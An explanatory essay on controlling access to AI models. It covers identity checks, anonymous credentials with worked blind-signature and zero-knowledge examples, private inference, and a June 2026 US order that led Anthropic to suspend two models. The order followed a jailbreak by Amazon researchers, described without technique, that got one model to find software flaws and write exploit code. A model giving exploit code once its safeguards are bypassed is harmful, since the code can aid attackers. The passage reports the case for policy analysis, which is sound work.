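The only direct evidence about chatbots concerns observation by other people on a shared account, rather than by a company. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared accounts for chatbots and other AI services, and interviewed 36. Users subtly changed what they did because others on the account could read their conversations. People may mind a flatmate reading their chats more than they mind an employee of a distant company doing so.

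Christakis (2026) argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some users to censor themselves and avoid the uses that would help them most, while others reveal too much because they wrongly assume their chats are private. That seems plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. A passport check is harder to ignore than a change in a privacy policy, but much less alarming than news of mass surveillance. The effect may also fade, as it did at Google.

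### People who can't pass the check

The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Many of them don't use AI, but a document requirement would be another obstacle for any who wanted to. Anthropic accepts photo documents from most countries but rejects temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement driving licence fails the check unless they have another document.

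Companies also turn away people they should have accepted. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans and won 42,000 of the appeals, or about 11%. These figures cover bans of every kind, and many of the accounts probably belonged to spammers who never expected to win an appeal. Still, a service of this size can make tens of thousands of mistakes in six months, not counting bans of honest people who didn't appeal.

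### Proving one fact and nothing else

A document check is fairly reliable because it reveals so much. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this point about age checks, where a government ID is more reliable than a ticked box but also gives the platform a great deal of sensitive information. Supporters of a middle position think companies can get a reliable answer without collecting that information.

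Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues applied the idea to people in a 2024 paper on personhood credentials. These digital credentials let a visitor prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, perhaps a government, would give each person only one credential. Neither the issuer nor the websites could follow that person from site to site, even if they pooled their records. The paper responded to AI systems that can pose convincingly as people.

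Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple make a similar case for AI hardware in an essay for IFP, an American think tank. A chip could, for example, certify that a model had passed a safety test without exposing the model. They compare this to the odometer, which made people more willing to buy used cars by letting sellers prove how far the cars had travelled. But dishonest sellers have long wound back odometers, which suggests that AI hardware could be tampered with too, and the FlexHEG enclosure is still untested.

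The best argument for the middle position is that companies rarely need to know a user's name.

| What the company wants to do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|
| Keep children out | The user is over 18 |
| Stop one person from opening many accounts | The user has no other account |
| Enforce a ban | The user is not someone it has banned |
| Serve only certain countries | The user lives in one of them |
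| Give security tools to professionals | The user holds a recognised qualification |
| Help police find an offender | The user's name |

Only the last purpose requires a name. McConvey (2026) argues in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* that the IDScan.net breach strengthens the case for privacy-preserving credentials.

### Blind signatures

An ordinary signed credential can still reveal who its owner is. If the issuer keeps a copy of everything it signs, it can later compare its records with a website's and work out who visited. In 1982 the cryptographer David Chaum proposed blind signatures, which let an issuer sign a message without seeing it.

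The method uses arithmetic with remainders, and "mod 55" means the remainder after dividing by 55. Suppose the issuer publishes two numbers, n = 55 and e = 3, and keeps a third, d = 27, secret. It signs a message m by calculating

s = m^d mod n

and anyone can check the signature, because s^e mod n gives back m.

A user, Anna, picks the message 7, which will serve as the serial number of a token. To hide it she picks a random blinding factor, 3, and calculates

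7 × 3^3 = 189, and 189 mod 55 = 24

She shows the issuer her passport and gives it the number 24. The issuer signs 24 with its secret key:

24^27 mod 55 = 29

Anna now removes the blinding factor by dividing by 3. In this arithmetic, that means multiplying by 37, because 3 × 37 = 111, which leaves a remainder of 1.

29 × 37 = 1,073, and 1,073 mod 55 = 28

She has a valid signature on 7. A website can confirm it with the issuer's public numbers, since 28^3 mod 55 = 7.

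This works because the issuer's secret power d undoes the cube on the blinding factor. Raising 7 × 3^3 to the power d gives 7^d × 3, and Anna divides out the 3.

The issuer saw only 24 and 29, which fit every possible message equally well. If Anna had chosen the message 2 and the blinding factor 23, for example, she would also have sent 24, but her token would have been (2, 18). So when a website receives the token (7, 28), the issuer can't tell that it was Anna's, even if the website hands over its records.

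Since the issuer can't read what it signs, the key it uses has to indicate what the token certifies. The issuer might use one key only for adults, so a website that accepted a token signed with that key would learn that the visitor was an adult. The website also keeps a list of spent serial numbers so that nobody can use a token twice. Real systems use numbers of more than 600 digits, because anyone can work out the secret key from a number as small as 55.

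### Bans without names

Single-use tokens work for an age check, but a company can't use them to recognise someone it has banned, because each token looks unrelated to the last. To enforce a ban, the company needs each user to have a pseudonym that stays the same at its service and differs at every other.

Suppose Anna's credential contains a secret number, 7, and a chatbot company has published a number of its own, 3. Her pseudonym there is

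3^7 mod 23 = 2

A second company uses the number 4, so it knows Anna as 4^7 mod 23 = 8. With realistically large numbers, nobody could work out her secret from the pseudonyms or tell that they belong to the same person. If the first company bans pseudonym 2, Anna can't get another one there, but her account at the second company is unaffected.

She also has to show that the pseudonym is hers without revealing the secret. A zero-knowledge proof does this in three steps. First she picks a random number, 4, and sends 3^4 mod 23 = 12. The company replies with a random challenge, say 5. She answers with 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which she can shorten to 6 because powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic. The company then makes two calculations:

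3^6 mod 23 = 16

12 × 2^5 mod 23 = 16

The results match. With large numbers, that would be very unlikely if Anna didn't know the secret. The company learns nothing else, because it could have produced a matching set of numbers itself by choosing the challenge and answer first and then working out the opening number that fits them.

She uses another zero-knowledge proof to show that her secret comes from a credential signed by an accepted issuer. Without this proof, she could invent a new secret for every account. Zero-knowledge proofs can also handle comparisons, so she could prove that the date of birth in the credential is more than 18 years ago without revealing the date.

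The cryptography hides only the information that passes through it. If Anna pays for her subscription with a card in her own name, or includes her name in emails she drafts in the chat window, the company can still tell who she is. Chaum designed blind signatures partly for anonymous payments, but AI companies mostly take cards.

### Services that can't read the conversation

Anonymous credentials keep a user's name from being linked to a conversation. Private inference services are designed to protect the contents of the conversation, using the server checks described earlier.

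Apple described the best-known example, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. It handles requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so only servers running approved software can read it, and Apple lists that software in a public log so outside researchers can inspect it. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. The request also carries a single-use token based on blind signatures, so Apple can confirm that it is legitimate without learning who sent it. The server is designed to keep nothing after it replies.

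WhatsApp uses a similar arrangement, in which anonymous credentials show that a request comes from a genuine copy of its app. Google announced its version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

A cloud service that advertises "confidential" computing might protect only the AI company's model weights and leave the user's text exposed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for two kinds of protection, one that hides the user's prompts and the model's answers and another that hides the weights. A company can adopt either without the other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that users should ideally be able to inspect where their data goes inside the system.

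Gloria Z suggests combining private inference with anonymous access checks. The protected software would refuse any request without a valid credential and run every prompt through a safety filter. Flagged conversations would go to a second private system, which would use published rules to decide what to do. Neither the company nor an auditor would need to link a user's identity to a conversation.

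This would preserve some of the defences against misuse, but probably not the most productive ones. The threat reports described earlier depend on investigators who read conversations and connect accounts. A protected system could count each pseudonym's suspicious requests and suspend the pseudonym automatically, but a scheme that nobody had written a rule for would be much harder to notice.

Physical attacks are less of a worry here than when a customer holds the machine, but Gloria Z points out that the timing and volume of traffic can identify a user even if nobody breaks the encryption. She also wants safeguards against a company steering one person's requests to a compromised server, a risk that explains why Apple hides who sent each request.

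### Systems already in use

Blind signatures have been in everyday use since 2022, when Apple began letting its devices give websites a signed token so that their owners don't have to solve a puzzle to prove they are human. The website learns that Apple vouches for the visitor's device, but not who the visitor is. The campaigners' objection to Google's plan for browsers applies here too, because anonymity doesn't help someone whose device isn't on the approved list.

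The European Commission published the first version of an age-check app in July 2025, and Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain agreed to test it. A user proves their age once to an approved issuer, for example with a national electronic ID. The app then receives a batch of signed statements that the user is over 18, and the specification recommends 30 per batch. The app gives each website a different statement, so two websites can't discover they have the same visitor.

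This design protects users' privacy better from websites than from the issuer. The issuer can see each statement it signs, so it could identify a visitor if a website shared its records. A blind signature would prevent this. The specification describes zero-knowledge proofs as a later addition that would also prevent this. Google uses such proofs for age checks in its Wallet app and published its code for them in July 2025.

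The cryptography in these systems runs fast enough on an ordinary phone. They mostly prove a person's age or a device's status, which is easier than limiting each person to one account.

### Lending, selling and replacing credentials

The token (7, 28) is a pair of numbers, so Anna could email it to a teenager. An issuer can make that harder by locking the credential inside a phone's security chip, much as OpenAI requires a physical key for its cybersecurity programme. But Anna could still lend the phone, or pass on other people's requests as the resellers do. Account sharing is already familiar to many users, and one person Song and colleagues interviewed knew of ten people using a single ChatGPT account.

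A lasting pseudonym at least makes lending risky, because the owner loses access if the borrower gets banned. It would also raise costs for large operations such as Alibaba's, just as a document check with a limit of one account per person would. A company could therefore make the check anonymous without losing this benefit.

If Anna loses her phone and the issuer gives her a new credential with a new secret, she also gets new pseudonyms, and any bans against her stop working. The issuer could prevent this by keeping a copy of her secret and restoring it, but anyone with the copy could calculate her pseudonym at every service and track her across them. A compromise is to allow only a few replacements, but this penalizes people who are careless or have been robbed.

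A stolen credential is hard to cancel because nobody is supposed to be able to recognise it. Credentials that expire after a few months, as in the European app, limit the damage, but users have to return to the issuer more often. Alternatively, the user could prove in zero knowledge that their credential isn't on a list of cancelled ones, which takes more computation and requires an up-to-date list.

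### Trusting the issuer

Cryptography can stop an issuer from tracking people, but the issuer can still create credentials for people who don't exist. A government could issue itself 10,000 credentials and use them to run 10,000 accounts, and an AI company would see only 10,000 valid pseudonyms. The company could refuse credentials from issuers it distrusts, but then everyone who depended on those issuers would lose access.

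Accepting several issuers makes users less dependent on any one of them, but it weakens the limit on accounts. If a company accepts credentials from three issuers that don't compare lists, one person can get three pseudonyms and still have access after two of them are banned.

A dishonest issuer could also sign Anna's token with a key that it uses for nobody else, and then recognise the token wherever it appears. Users' software can prevent this by checking that everyone sees the same public key. It is harder to protect anonymity when few people collect credentials. If only three people collect one on a given evening and one of them opens an account a minute later, the issuer has a one-in-three chance of guessing who it was, even without other information.

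An anonymous credential also does not help people who have no accepted identity document, because the issuer still has to establish who they are. It may exclude more people if it works only on recent phones.

### Catching a serious offender

The hardest problem for the middle position is that some investigations need the user's real name. A company can ban pseudonym 2 for asking how to make a virus more contagious, but the police can't question the user without knowing who they are.

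One answer is to attach an encrypted copy of the user's name to each account and divide the decryption key among several parties, such as a court, a regulator and a privacy organisation. If all three had to agree, one corrupt official couldn't unmask anybody. But, as with chip licences, a single party that refused or lost its share of the key could prevent a user from being identified in a genuine emergency.

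Users would then have to trust those parties as well as the mathematics. A government could also widen by law the list of offences for which the parties had to cooperate. The growth in requests to OpenAI suggests that authorities would use such a power more as they got used to it. People afraid of prosecution over reproductive health would have good reason to doubt their names were safe, especially if the court holding part of the key was in a state that prosecuted such cases.

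A company could avoid this dispute for most of its users by asking for names only where tracing matters most, such as in advanced work on hacking or dangerous biology, and accepting anonymous credentials otherwise. But Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, so Claude users who are asked for identification can't yet choose the option that reveals less.

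## Who can withdraw permission, and what users lose

Whoever gives permission to run a model can usually take it back. In June 2026, for example, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer worldwide.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra filters to block hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

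Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about the jailbreak (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, and Dario Amodei refused.

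At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by a law firm that had represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

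The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If they were right, attackers could get whatever the order denied them from Kimi, which an order to an American company could not affect.

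On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often, so the model is slightly less useful than it was before.

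### Whether the government had the power

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds. The first is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, though this does not readily explain why Canadians were cut off.

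It is also doubtful whether using a model on Anthropic's servers counts as an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay in the data centre and only text crosses the border. The department had told companies for years that remote use of software fell outside its export rules. Rozenshtein still thought the order had a plausible basis, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and an answer containing exploit code might qualify. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that the letter named the models, not particular answers, and did not specify which controlled items the answers would help anyone make.

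No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. The claim of "existential" harm seems doubtful, since Fable 5 had been out for three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The remote access rule of November doesn't answer the question either, because it regulates chips.

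On 18 June four members of Congress, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, also wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask for an explanation. Their questions included who would decide whether to restore access, by what criteria and when, and whether other developers would get similar letters (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The department lifted the controls 12 days later without publishing any criteria. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

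Three of the four signatories introduced bills that month. Obernolte and Franklin were among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which would put the most advanced models under federal oversight. Lieu was a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

### A narrower cut

Supporters of identity checks can point out that Anthropic cut off Americans only because it couldn't tell who they were. If it had already known each user's nationality, it could have obeyed the order and kept serving everyone else. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. The sequence in which access returned also helps the case for identity checks. Mythos 5 came back first, to organisations that the government could name and vet, while the public waited for Fable 5.

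But the check would have had to establish nationality, which Anthropic's present one often doesn't. Anthropic accepts a driving licence, which a foreigner living in Ohio can get. Most citizens could prove their nationality with a passport, but US export law treats permanent residents like citizens, so a French engineer with a green card would have to show the card as well. Business accounts would be even harder to check, because Anthropic would need to know the nationality of each employee. Legion would have passed a check on the company because it is American, but the order was meant to exclude foreigners like its Canadian developers.

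Identity checks would therefore have protected only Americans from the order, which lasted 18 days. They would also have required a large share of the hundreds of millions of people Anthropic says it serves to submit documents in advance.

Opponents think the switch itself is dangerous, because an official who can turn off a model will be tempted to do so. A switch that could cut off only some users might be used more often. The June order hurt American businesses, and Rozenshtein noted that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. A ban affecting only foreigners would have created less pressure at home.

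The complaint that there were no clear rules is better documented. White House officials first told *Wired* that Anthropic could release the models again only if it guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its leading models, which security experts said might be impossible. Two weeks later the government accepted a filter that blocked one technique. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick then wrote that officials had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much vaguer condition than fixing a jailbreak. His letter lifting the controls also reserves the right to reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

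The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that AI companies would have to keep watching for the next "creative" use of the law. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to the selective use of export controls against a company the administration already disliked. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. That dispute doesn't prove the June order was a punishment, since Amazon's report was real, but published criteria would have made the suspicion easier to test.

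### Requests that are hard to refuse

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government review their most advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The review was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Under the voluntary approach, OpenAI agreed to a government request to release its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June only to a small group of organisations whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI had not planned this restriction, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a leaked memo that it was not the company's preferred method. CAISI carried out further safety tests before OpenAI released the models to everyone about two weeks later. Lau and colleagues quote a White House official who said the administration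 had not approved the release because "no such permission is required or granted".

That is legally correct, as far as anyone outside the government can tell. But OpenAI received its request in the same month that Anthropic refused one and got an order within days. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) asks how voluntary the review can be after that. A company can decline, but it can't tell from any published standard whether an order will follow. The executive order called for a classified process to decide which models are advanced enough for review. By late July the White House had shared draft standards with the leading developers, but it had not published them by the end of that month.

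The AI Kill Switch Act would legally require the kind of switch that Anthropic used in June. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Anthropic could already shut its models down within hours, but it had no way to suspend only some users, and its customers had no fair procedure. A duty to maintain a switch would not by itself provide either. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then.

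### Companies, chip makers and foreign governments

Most withdrawals are far smaller than the one in June. When a company closes an account, the user loses access to that company's models and perhaps years of saved conversations, but can switch to a competitor the same day. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 were of this kind. A business that has built a product on one model loses more.

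Companies also withdraw access for commercial reasons from users who have broken no rules. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf makes coding software, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Two months later OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. It restored the model for paying customers within days because many users complained.

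A chip maker with a kill switch could do more damage, because a disabled chip can't run anybody's model. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained hidden controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in August that its chips did not have kill switches and should not. He argued that a hidden control would help hackers, and gave the example of the Clipper chip, which the US government designed in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls while letting the authorities listen in. Researchers soon found flaws in the design.

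Reber's example is a good argument against secret controls. Supporters of chip licences want a public mechanism, and some would require several states to sign each new rule, so the comparison with the Clipper chip is only partly fair. But a public mechanism still creates something for a thief to steal or a government to misuse, and Nvidia would still lose sales. A proposal in Congress was enough to raise the suspicion behind China's questions, because a buyer can't inspect tens of billions of transistors for a hidden control.

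Foreign governments have similar worries about American models. The June order treated users in Canada and Britain the same as users in China. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the order came just as the G7 countries were meeting. European officials already had an example from ordinary software. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never cut off the court itself.

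A government that moves from another foreign provider to a Chinese company's online service can still have its access cut off from abroad, particularly if Beijing restricts access to its best models, as it has reportedly considered doing. Downloading the weights avoids this risk with either provider.

### A model on one's own machine

The 12 June letter to Anthropic would not have disrupted someone running an open-weight model on their own server, because neither the letter nor a decision by the model's developer could affect a file already on their disk. This is the practical side of the argument that owners should control their machines, and it matters to people who don't object to safety rules but need their systems to work reliably.

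That independence has limits. A government can still make it illegal to use the model, and a business that depends on federal contracts will obey. Users also have to do their own maintenance, including repairing security flaws in the program that runs the model. An open-weight model that needs regular approval from a licence server is no more independent than Claude, whatever machine it runs on.

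Many users could protect themselves without full independence. A law firm that uses Claude every day might keep an open-weight model ready on a rented server and accept answers from a model some months behind during a suspension. Spencer Fane expects contracts to start requiring suppliers to show that they can switch models in this way. It also recommends clauses specifying who pays when a government order makes a model unavailable, because an 18-day suspension is much longer than the outages for which suppliers usually give credits, but may be too short to let a customer cancel.

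### Safeguards, and which of them exist

Almost every safeguard that critics of the June order want already exists somewhere, though seldom for AI models.

| Safeguard | Where something like it exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Entry rules for Anthropic's security programme; the numerical threshold in the remote access rule | Criteria for ordering a model's withdrawal |
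| Notice and reasons | European Union law on online platforms | Clear coverage of chatbots; any equivalent for government orders |
| Appeal | Anthropic's form for banned users | A decision by someone outside the company |
| Independent review | The courts | Speed |
| Several key-holders | The master key for the internet's address system | Use in AI chips, where only designs exist |
| A rule for when the server fails | Google's on-premises Gemini, which stops after 30 minutes | A rule for when the company closes |

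The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give suspended users reasons, an internal appeal and access to an outside body for settling disputes. Lawmakers wrote it with social networks and online shops in mind, and it doesn't clearly cover private conversations with a model. The internet's address system is a useful precedent for sharing control of a key. At least three of seven trusted volunteers have to attend before anyone can use its master key, and the arrangement has worked since 2010.

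Anthropic has begun work on criteria for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would have scored close to zero on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same thing. The government might have scored it differently, but the two sides would at least have been arguing about the same questions. Because the companies are writing the scale that will be used to judge them, an outside body will need to apply it.

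A court can temporarily block a government measure within weeks, but a full ruling takes much longer, and an AI model can become outdated in that time. Anthropic sued the Pentagon over the supply chain label in March 2026, and Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the label on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In a separate case, a divided appeals court later sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

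Emergency orders could instead expire by default. When a US federal court issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, the order normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under the same limit, the government would have had to justify the June controls to a judge by 26 June. It could still have acted within hours on 12 June, which matters if the next jailbreak is as dangerous as officials feared this one was.

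A grace period that keeps machines running when a licence server fails also lets banned users keep running models. Suppose each licence lasts for a time T and machines renew it halfway through. Every machine then always has at least T/2 left, so an outage shorter than that stops nobody. But a user who expects to lose permission can renew, disconnect, and carry on for the full T. Two-week licences would therefore keep machines running through a week's outage, but would also let a banned user continue for up to two weeks. Guaranteeing compliance within the 90 minutes that Anthropic had in June would require licences of 90 minutes or less, and any outage longer than 45 minutes would then start shutting down people who had done nothing wrong.

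The right value of T depends on what the model can do. A hospital's note-taking system could reasonably have a licence lasting months, while a model that can write exploits might need one lasting hours. Buyers of important software often have a third party hold a copy of the source code and release it if the supplier fails. A model's owner could similarly deposit a final, permanent licence to be released if the owner goes out of business, though a regulator might prefer that such a licence never be released for a dangerous model.
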